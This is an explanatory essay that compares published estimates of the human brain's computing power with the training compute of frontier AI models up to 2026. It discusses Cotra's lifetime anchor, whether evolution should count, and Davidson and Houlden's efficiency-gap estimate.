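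Randal Koene, another participant, later questioned whether the workshop's report could answer the question. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he said the report concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and did not address system identification, which means working out what an unknown system does. He considers this problem fundamental to deciding how much detail an emulation needs.

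### What brain-emulation research has found since

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls the level of detail needed to emulate a brain "a central, unresolved question". It describes the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain" and cites the range Sandberg and Bostrom gave in 2008, from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to avoid the finest levels of detail. Simulations that track individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds or less, and a few microseconds at best, while many important processes in a neuron take milliseconds to seconds. Emulating even one neuron this way for a useful length of time currently seems unrealistic. They expect atomic simulations to be useful mainly for setting the parameters of simpler models.

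Their own estimates use a single-compartment spiking neuron and a more detailed neuron with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments. For a mouse brain, these models take 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. At the same rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would take about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology estimate also uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, but it is about 30,000 times the top of that range. It uses 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five, which accounts for a factor of about 2,000, and most of the rest comes from the tenfold error in counting milliseconds.

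Estimates therefore vary by several orders of magnitude with the number of compartments assumed per neuron, and the evidence on how many are needed is thin. Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five are enough in many situations, but they cite Carlsmith for it, so their report doesn't independently support his lower estimates. They add that highly detailed models could require hundreds. Neither of their models includes lasting changes in synapses, so an emulation built on them could not form new memories. The models are therefore a poor guide to how much computation the brain uses to learn.

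Researchers have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum, the densely packed region at the back of the brain, with 68 billion spiking neurons. On Japan's K computer, which could perform about 10^16 FLOP/s, the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. If speed increased in proportion to computing power, running it in real time would take a machine capable of about 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The simulation probably required much less arithmetic than this, because such simulations spend much of their time moving data between memory and processors.

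Lu and colleagues simulated a whole brain, with 86 billion spiking neurons, on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. After they fitted the model to scans of people's brains during a visual task, its activity had a correlation of 0.75 with the scans across the cortex. But these scans average over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a model could match them without being able to do what the neurons do. The simulation is good evidence that a spiking network of this size is feasible, but very weak evidence that one would be intelligent.

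Small animals offer a better test, because researchers can compare a model with a nearly complete map of the brain and with the animal's behaviour. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* now reproduce some basic behaviours. Whole-brain models built from the fruit fly's wiring diagram have correctly predicted how its circuits work in feeding and grooming. Most brain models largely leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Modellers can evidently reproduce some behaviour without them, but feeding and grooming are much simpler than learning a language. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and using models to find out which details are essential.

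### The limit set by the brain's energy use

Carlsmith's limit method aims to find an upper bound on the brain's computation without deciding which biological details matter. It starts from Landauer's principle, which gives the least heat a system must release when it erases one bit of information. Erasing information means losing the ability to recover an earlier state. For example, if a computer adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the answer, nobody can tell from the 5 whether it started with 2 and 3 or with 1 and 4.

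The minimum heat per bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the calculation for the brain is:

- Energy per bit erased: 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules
- Energy used per second at 20 watts: 20 joules
- Maximum erasures per second: 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

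To convert this into FLOP/s, one has to assume how many bits the brain erases for each FLOP that a computer would need to do the same work. The ceiling depends heavily on the answer:

| Bits erased per FLOP | Ceiling, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| 32 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10^17 |

One bit per FLOP is a simple and fairly generous assumption. Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only a 32-bit result loses about 32 bits. A conventional chip loses far more (10,000 bits is an illustrative figure) because each addition passes through many logic gates that discard information. The number of bits assumed can determine whether an estimate is physically possible. The estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s based on the network of Beniaguev and colleagues is below the ceiling at one bit per FLOP but ten times above it at 32.

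Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more compute than the limit method's upper bound. He found some of the arguments for this persuasive, including some that don't rely directly on Landauer's principle. Several of the experts he consulted, though not all, were quite confident in these arguments, and his other methods gave lower estimates.

The brain's energy use per signal also suggests that it works far below the ceiling of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through synapses every second, the brain uses 7 million to 700 million times the Landauer minimum per spike, given its 20-watt power budget. To reach the ceiling, it would have to do at least 7 million useful FLOP per spike and waste almost no energy. This seems very unlikely, because neurons use much of their energy to pump ions back across their membranes.

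Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive. Its weak point is the conversion from bits to FLOP, which no law of physics fixes. In principle, a system that keeps enough information to run each step backwards can compute without erasing anything, and Landauer's principle then sets no minimum energy for the computation. A warm, noisy brain doesn't seem to be such a system, but Landauer's principle alone can't rule out the possibility. A computer might also need many FLOP to imitate a physical process that erases few bits.

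Many chemical processes are like that, so the ceiling doesn't limit how much computation it takes to simulate them. The molecules in a sealed glass of water at room temperature collide constantly without any power supply, but a computer would need an enormous amount of computation to follow every collision. Simulating the brain's chemistry can therefore take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s without contradicting Landauer's principle, and Sandberg and Bostrom's metabolome estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s is about 1,400 times higher than that. But if the brain's useful computation erases at least one bit per FLOP, it can't amount to 10^25 FLOP/s.

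### Dettmers's argument for counting more biology

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that most forecasters had badly underestimated the brain's computing power. He mainly criticized the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had multiplied the number of synapses by 200 calculations per second to get about 2 × 10^16. Dettmers estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s and concluded that runaway progress in AI was unlikely this century.

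He argues that neuroscientists have since found much more going on inside neurons. Dendrites produce their own spikes, neurons can learn without firing, and they switch genes on and off to make the proteins they need. He compares a neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network often used to process images. In his comparison, the synapses supply the input, and a spike in a dendrite acts somewhat like max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest of several neighbouring signals. He calls his estimate a lower bound because he mostly leaves out the workings of proteins and genes.

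Several of Dettmers's starting numbers look much too high. He assigns almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum and gives its neurons an average of 25,000 synapses each. The cerebellum that Yamazaki and colleagues simulated, based on anatomical studies, has 5.4 trillion synapses for 68 billion neurons, or about 80 each. Dettmers also puts the average firing rate at about 200 spikes per second, far more than the brain's energy supply can support. Estimates that rely on either number are too high by a factor of at least 100.

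His point about dendrites is stronger. But he has to show that reproducing their extra processing takes a lot of compute, and attempts to imitate single neurons with artificial networks give mixed evidence on that.

Even if genes turn out to be essential to thought, they may add little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom note that gene activity changes over minutes to hours. A model that updated 20,000 genes in each of 10^11 neurons once a minute, at 10 FLOP per update, would need about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than a millionth of Dettmers's total. Including another biological process therefore doesn't by itself justify raising the estimate by orders of magnitude.

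Dettmers is sceptical of brain simulations as evidence about AI. He objects that they reproduce the brain's electrical signals without showing what the signals achieve, and says a simulated visual system would be more informative if it could recognise images. The same objection applies to his own estimate, because discoveries about dendrites and proteins show that neurons are complicated, but not how much of that complexity a machine would need to be intelligent.

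### A test for high estimates

A high estimate may measure useful computation, or it may measure the computation needed to describe the physical system that performs it. One way to tell is to find the largest contributor to the total and ask what the brain could no longer do if a simple average or formula replaced it. Tuszynski (2006) gives the highest figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 10^28 FLOP/s, by treating the building blocks of microtubules (tiny tubes that help support a cell) as bits that switch every nanosecond. Those individual switches would count as useful computation only if they affected what a person can think or learn.

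Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a brain model at the highest resolution researchers can manage, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changes. Nobody can do this with a human brain yet, but the worm and the fly are realistic candidates. For electrophysiology, the most useful result would show how many compartments each neuron needs. Intelligence could require 10^22 FLOP/s only if a brain with 10,000 compartments per neuron could do things that a brain with five per neuron could not.

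## Lifetime learning budgets compared with frontier training runs

The largest AI training runs with public estimates used between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. A human brain performs less computation than that in thirty years if it runs at 10^17 FLOP/s or below, which includes all of Carlsmith's main range. The brain performs more under all three of Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation estimates, although the lowest, 10^18 FLOP/s, is close enough that small changes in method can reverse the result. The claim that AI training uses more computation than a person's upbringing is therefore true if the brain figure is an amount of compute that would be enough to match the brain's abilities, but not if it is the amount needed to simulate the brain in detail.

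### Three formulas

The comparison needs a brain compute estimate *F* in FLOP/s, a learning period *T* in seconds, and the training compute *C* of an AI model in FLOP.

- Lifetime learning budget = *F* × *T*
- Budget ratio = *C* ÷ (*F* × *T*)
- Break-even estimate = *C* ÷ *T*

If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and learns for 10^9 seconds, its lifetime learning budget is 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP then has a budget ratio of 500, meaning that its training used as much computation as 500 people's lifetime learning. The break-even estimate for this model is 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the brain runs faster than that, a person's learning used more computation than the model's training. Calculating the break-even estimate doesn't require an estimate of the brain's speed, so one can calculate it first and then consider whether the brain is likely to be above or below it.

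The usual value of *T*, 10^9 seconds, is a round number equal to almost 32 years. Other reasonable choices are somewhat shorter. The table is based on 16 waking hours a day.

| Learning period | Seconds | Break-even for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 9.5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^17 |
| 30 years, waking hours only | 6.3 × 10^8 | 8 × 10^17 |
| 20 years | 6.3 × 10^8 | 8 × 10^17 |
| 20 years, waking hours only | 4.2 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^18 |

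The shortest of these is 2.4 times shorter than 10^9 seconds, a small difference next to the factor of 10,000 between the ends of Carlsmith's range. It matters only for brain estimates that are already near break-even. One reason to include sleep is that neurons keep firing through the night, and the budget is supposed to count everything the brain computes. The formula makes a larger simplification by assuming that a baby's brain computes at the same rate as an adult's.

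### Cotra's lifetime anchor

The figure of 10^24 FLOP comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy. The report estimates how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the algorithms of 2020. "Transformative" means roughly that the model could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The report considers six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity. Under the "lifetime anchor" hypothesis, training would take as much computation as a child's brain performs on the way to adulthood, give or take a modest factor.

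Her lifetime budget of 10^24 FLOP, calculated from the same inputs as the example above, was only about ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft.

Cotra didn't think 10^24 FLOP would be enough, even if a human lifetime was the right comparison. She multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", to get a median of about 10^27 FLOP, partly because AI models of the time already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She also drew on a brief investigation by Paul Christiano of how human technology compares with nature's. Human-made things tended to take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts,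 but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. A lifetime of learning seemed to her more like manufacturing something than running it.

Even with the extra factor of 1,000, she gave the lifetime anchor hypothesis a weight of only about 5%. If it were right, there was a substantial chance that a transformative model could have been trained with less compute than AlphaStar used, and a large chance that training one would have cost $30 million to $1 billion. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had trained such a model. For this reason alone, she removed about 30% of the hypothesis's probability. She also thought the hypothesis conflicted with plenty of evidence that machines need many more examples than people do to learn a similar skill. She put 65% of her weight on three hypotheses in which developers train a conventional neural network somewhat larger than the brain, with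 medians from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

Byrnes gave the lifetime anchor much more credit in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from deep learning, that people could understand it, and that nobody has found it yet, though he says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions. Cotra's main objections are weak under these assumptions, because the data requirements of deep networks are poor evidence about a different kind of algorithm, and companies can't have trained a model with an algorithm that nobody knows.

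Byrnes also objects to the factor of 1,000. He argues that Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a digital computer would need, so multiplying again because human technology is worse than nature's counts the same disadvantage twice. By his rough estimate, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, already 10,000 times as much as a brain, and the extra factor would raise that to 200 megawatts without justification. He guesses that the factor should be well below 1 after a few years of engineering because, as he argues in later work, programmers can write an algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. He also thinks 30 years is generous, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults.

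The charge of double counting is fair about hardware, but Cotra's factor also covers worse learning, which Carlsmith's figure leaves out because it assumes the right software. Cotra and Byrnes disagree less than the weights suggest, because Cotra asked how much compute the algorithms of 2020 would need, while Byrnes asked how much a brain-like algorithm would need. The sudden-jump argument depends on Byrnes's question, but his answer isn't evidence that such an algorithm exists or can be found, because he assumes both.

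### Should evolution count?

A newborn's brain is the product of about 600 million years of natural selection, whereas an AI model usually starts its training with random connection strengths. Some people therefore think the brain's training compute should include evolution. If it does, no AI model has been trained with anywhere near as much compute as the brain, whichever estimate of *F* is right.

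For another of her six hypotheses, the evolution anchor, Cotra roughly estimated how much computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, the total would be 10^41 FLOP, or 200 trillion times as much as a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

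The case for counting evolution is that it gave babies things an AI model has to learn in training. Cotra mentions an intuitive grasp of what faces look like, how languages are structured and how objects move, and the expectation that objects have edges. Evolution may also have produced the ability to learn new skills quickly. Selecting for that ability takes a long time because each trial lasts years, and she thought an AI model might need similarly long trials to acquire it. On this view, childhood is a short final stage in which a nearly finished system adapts to its surroundings, so it is unfair to compare it with the whole training of a model that starts from nothing.

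The main argument on the other side is that the genome is too small to hold the results of much training. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), an estimate of whether developers will be able to afford human-level models, gives the genome's size as 7.5 × 10^8 bytes and concludes that it could not carry individual settings for 10^14 synapses. That is one bit for about every 17,000 synapses. GPT-3's 175 billion connection strengths, stored at 16 bits each, take up over 400 times as much space as the entire genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Evolution therefore can't have passed down anything like a trained network, only instructions for growing a network that learns.

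Byrnes compares the genome to an AI system's source code, and learning within a lifetime to its training. In this analogy, evolution corresponds to the work of the AI researchers who wrote the code. Nobody includes decades of research in a model's training compute, so a consistent comparison leaves out evolution too.

Both sides have a point, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to find and very useful once found. The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have stored, but not how much learning those few bytes save. The sudden-jump argument depends on when the search has to be done. Once someone has discovered a learning algorithm, everyone else can use it without repeating the search. Evolution therefore bears mainly on whether researchers can find the algorithm, and much less on how much computation a training run would need once they have. The exception is inborn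 knowledge, since a developer with the brain's learning algorithm would still have to supply the equivalent of a baby's instincts. Cotra expected this to take "somewhat more computation", either for trial and error or for extra learning at the start.

If researchers had to search as evolution did, the sudden-jump argument would fail, because 10^41 FLOP is far out of reach. But 10^41 is probably much too high for a deliberate search. Evolution's populations were as large as their habitats could support, regardless of how much computation that used, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Cotra points out that AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons.

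The compute estimate also grows if it includes other learners in the same generation. Suppose it takes 10,000 serious students to produce one world champion at the board game Go. At 10^15 FLOP/s, their combined learning takes 10^28 FLOP, which is more than any known training run. This total matters if an AI model is judged against the best human in a field. For skills that nearly everyone acquires, such as speaking, one lifetime is the right amount.

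### Estimates of training compute

Few companies now say how much compute they use, so most of the figures for recent models are outside estimates.

| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Break-even estimate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^17 |
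| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 10^27 | nearly 10^18 |

The GPT models are from OpenAI, Claude is from Anthropic, and Grok is from xAI. The GPT-3 figure agrees with OpenAI's own paper. The figures for GPT-4, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 come from Epoch AI's 2025 list of very large models. The Grok 4 figure also dates from 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative cited it that September when it asked forecasters, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. A year later, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

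The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is newer and less well documented. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), which also gives the GPT-3.5 figure, puts it at nearly 10^27 FLOP, more than fifty million times the figure for OpenAI's first GPT model. The investor and blogger Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, gives the same figures and credits them to the New York Times. Neither article explains the method behind them, and Internazionale warns that they are estimates because the companies don't share details.

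A rough check suggests that the Astra figure is plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the Astra run the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Each chip is from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation and can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If 40% of that capacity went to useful work, 100,000 chips would take about four months to perform 10^27 FLOP. But OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted, and half or twice that time would be just as plausible.

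Other closed models released in 2026, including those from Anthropic and Google, seem to have no public compute estimate that could go in the table. They didn't necessarily take more compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5.

### How researchers make the estimates

The most reliable method is to count the operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, explains the rule for ordinary neural networks. Running one token through the network takes about 2 FLOP per connection, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the connections takes about twice as much again, for a total of 6. With GPT-3's 175 billion connections and 300 billion tokens, the calculation is:

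6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

This almost exactly matches the figure in the table. For models that use only some of their connections on each token, the count includes only the active ones.

If the developer hasn't published those numbers, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved, which is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, at a cost of $490 million. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so this implies 2.7 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP at typical efficiency, less than the published 5 × 10^26. The difference is unimportant compared with the uncertainty in the chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from information about Grok-3 and from xAI statements that it calls vague.

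As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose training compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the scores of the model in question. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's GPT-4.5 figure comes from this method. Such estimates are accurate enough to compare with a brain estimate, but Epoch AI warns against using them to study how performance depends on compute, because they are derived from performance.

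Epoch AI labels the training compute estimates in its database by how accurate it expects them to be. It expects a "confident" estimate to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. Its example of a speculative estimate is the one for GPT-4, which it based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

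### What the figures leave out or mix together

Epoch AI counts all operations equally, even though multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes a chip more work than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. The precision a developer used is often unclear. For MedBERT, a small medical model, the missing details about precision and chip features could change the estimate by a factor of four. The same problem affects brain estimates, since the additions Carlsmith counts at synapses need only low precision.

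Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, makes the totals harder to interpret. Developers now use a lot of it to teach models to reason. It tends to keep chips less busy than learning from existing text does, because the model has to write out each attempt token by token, so chip-hours are a poorer guide to FLOP. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1 or o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models. Epoch records fine-tuning, the additional training of a finished model, in a separate column, so what counts toward the total depends partly on how a developer describes its own work. It is also unclear what the newspaper figure for GPT-6 Astra covers.

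The brain's budget covers an even broader mix, including all the computation for seeing, walking and keeping the heart beating, whether or not any learning takes place. Counting only learning would make the budget smaller and the budget ratio higher.

The largest omission from Epoch AI's figures is the work developers do before the final run, including experiments and, normally, failed runs. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. At the price of Grok 4's training, $9 billion would pay for 18 runs, so counting all of it would multiply the budget ratio by about 18 and raise the break-even estimate to about 10^19 FLOP/s. But this is only fair if the brain's total also includes some of evolution's computation,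 since research and evolution are both searches for a design that works. Comparing one final run with one lifetime excludes both searches.

### The comparison

The table uses a learning period of 10^9 seconds and a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. The last column gives the earliest model in the previous table whose training compute exceeds the lifetime learning budget.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Origin | Lifetime budget, FLOP | Budget ratio | First listed model to exceed it |
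|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 | 50,000 | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10^14 | Byrnes | 10^23 | 5,000 | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10^15 | Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^24 | 500 | GPT-3.5 (2022) |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range | 10^26 | 5 | Grok-3 (2025) |
| 10^18 | Emulation, spiking network | 10^27 | 0.5 | None |
| 10^21 | Dettmers | 10^30 | 0.0005 | None |
| 10^22 | Emulation, electrophysiology | 10^31 | 0.00005 | None |
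| 10^25 | Emulation, metabolome | 10^34 | 0.00000005 | None |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the estimate of brain compute. The largest error Epoch AI allows for, a factor of 31 in either direction, would move the break-even estimate to between 1.6 × 10^16 and 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That could change the answer for 10^17 and 10^18, but not for the other rows. The answer for 10^18 is the easiest to change. Counting only twenty years of waking hours lowers the budget from 10^27 to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which the Grok 4 run exceeds. GPT-6 Astra almost reaches the full 10^27.

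A ratio above 1 means that the AI model used more computation than the person, but not necessarily that it learned less efficiently. Efficiency also depends on what each can do after learning.

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, AI training runs have only recently used more computation than a person does in a lifetime. GPT-3, released in 2020, used less than a third of a lifetime budget. Models overtook the budget around 2022, and by 2025 the largest run used several hundred times as much, while the brain estimate stayed the same. Developers can raise the ratio of training compute to lifetime compute by buying more chips, which is a reason for caution about treating it as a fixed measure of how wasteful deep learning is.

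The newer figures also weaken MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim of a 100,000-fold difference in learning efficiency, which relied on a projected 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6. If GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, the same calculation gives a difference of about 1,000-fold. Their estimate would then be about 100 times too high, even if their figure for the brain is right.

Cotra also put the median of her lifetime anchor at 10^27 FLOP, before she adjusted it for the absence of transformative models in 2020. On that hypothesis, a run of this size had about an even chance of being able to produce a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, which researchers have since improved. Astra appeared only in September 2026, too recently for anyone to judge its effect on economic growth. If growth stays near 3% over the next few years despite several runs of this size, the lifetime anchor will look less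 likely, at least for deep learning. That would not count against Byrnes's version, which concerns an algorithm that nobody has tried.

Larger runs will raise the break-even estimate. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, although Astra's run, fourteen months after Grok 4's, was only about twice as large. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4's every month by the end of 2027. A developer using the whole site for four months could train a model on about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The break-even estimate would then be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, well above the spiking-network estimate.

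Training runs are much further from the other two emulation estimates. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, runs would pass the electrophysiology budget of 10^31 FLOP in 2031 and the metabolome budget of 10^34 FLOP around the end of 2035. But at Grok 4's price per FLOP, the first run would cost about $10 trillion and the second about $10 quadrillion, many times annual world output. Chips would have to become far cheaper for the growth to last that long.

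## From a budget ratio to an efficiency gap

The efficiency gap is how many times more computation an AI method needs than the brain to reach the same performance. It equals the budget ratio only if the model and the person end up equally capable. Otherwise the ratio needs a correction for performance:

Efficiency gap = budget ratio × (compute the AI method needs to match the person ÷ compute the developer actually used)

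Suppose a model has a budget ratio of 500. If it is worse than the person and would need 100 times as much training with the same method to catch up, the efficiency gap is 50,000. If it is better and a tenth of its training would have been enough to match the person, the gap is 50. If the method could never learn the task with any amount of training, the gap is infinite.

### Where models are ahead of people and behind them

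Models in 2026 are better than people at some things and worse at others, so the correction differs from task to task. Nobody can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, but many language models can, as Epoch AI notes in an article on which jobs AI will automate next. Models also know about far more subjects than any one person. If it took 50 specialists to cover everything a model knows, the fair comparison would be with 50 lifetimes of learning, and a ratio of 500 would fall to 10.

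A developer can also train a model once and copy it, while every person has to learn separately. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that companies can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" in training because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. Copying lowers the cost per AI worker, but it doesn't make the learning algorithm better, so it shouldn't count towards the efficiency gap.

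People are still better than AI models at learning new things. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that models are rapidly overtaking experts on well-specified tasks with checkable answers. People keep an advantage, though a shrinking one, in original work, physical tasks, learning from few examples, knowing the limits of their own knowledge, and long projects that demand high reliability. Models also tend to lose old skills when developers train them on new material, so they can't keep learning on the job as an employee does.

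AI systems train on far more data than people learn from. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many. Patel also gives the example of driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. He says self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than the teenager, even if all sixteen years of the teenager's earlier experience count as training data.

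*EdgeBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents learn while they work by measuring how much they improve in two hours on each of 18 tasks. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Later models turned a larger share of their attempts into improvements, so the gain didn't come only from making more attempts. These results compare models only with one another, but they suggest the correction for learning new tasks is changing quickly.

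For reading and summarising a long document, the efficiency gap is probably much smaller than the budget ratio. For learning an unfamiliar job, which is the case supporters of the sudden-jump argument care about, it is probably larger.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

One way to avoid these complications is to compare a person with a future AI that is equally capable by definition. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine an AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training it takes 10^28 FLOP, and they use 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning:

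10^28 ÷ 10^24 = 10^4

The gap is thus four orders of magnitude. They call this a "very toy calculation" and widen the result to between two and six.

The calculation also requires the trained AI to use its computation as productively as a person does. An AI that needed a thousand times as much hardware to match an expert would not have reached the same performance in this sense. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that each FLOP is as useful for research in the AI as in an expert's brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) makes the same assumption in reaching the 100,000-fold gap that MacAskill and Moorhouse also report.

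The figure of 10^24 FLOP comes from a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. Its last column adds four to ten orders of magnitude, because Davidson and Houlden think software could surpass the brain by that much.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Lifetime budget, FLOP | Gap, orders of magnitude | Gap plus room beyond the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 6 | 10 to 16 |
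| 10^15 | 10^24 | 4 | 8 to 14 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 2 | 6 to 12 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 1 | 5 to 11 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | −2 | 2 to 8 |

A gap of −2 means the person used 100 times as much computation as the AI to reach the same ability. In that case, the AI company's method would be more efficient than the brain's, and copying the brain would make it less efficient.

Davidson and Houlden mean their interval of two to six orders of magnitude to cover uncertainty about both the brain's compute and the AI's training. But Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, produces the whole interval even if the AI takes exactly 10^28 FLOP to train. If the AI took 10^27 FLOP and the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the gap would be one order. If the AI took 10^30 FLOP and the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the gap would be eight. With training fixed at 10^28 FLOP, the full published range for the brain,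 which reaches 10^25 FLOP/s, gives gaps from 6 down to −6 orders. It is reasonable to leave out most of the high estimates, since they measure the compute needed to simulate biology, but the interval is still too narrow.

The brain estimate also affects their definition of the AI. They suppose that the company has 10^21 FLOP/s to run it. At 10^15 FLOP/s per person, that is enough for a million human equivalents, close to the 900,000 needed to run 30 copies of each of 1,000 researchers at 30 times human speed. At 10^18 FLOP/s per person, it is enough for only 1,000, or one per researcher. The AI would then meet the definition only if each of its FLOPs were about 900 times as useful as one in the brain.

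Davidson and Houlden convert the gap into time by treating each order of magnitude as a year of AI progress. They attribute half of recent progress to better software and half to more computing power, so software alone would take about eight years at recent rates to close a gap of four orders of magnitude. They expect AI researchers to speed this up, and put the probability that more than three years of total progress would fit into one year at about 60%. But they don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a major change of paradigm. An untried brain-like algorithm would be such a change, but their model extrapolates smooth trends and leaves it out.

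### Room for improvement beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden don't consider the brain the best possible learner. They list seven ways to improve on it and guess how much each could save:

| Improvement | Saving |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
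| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
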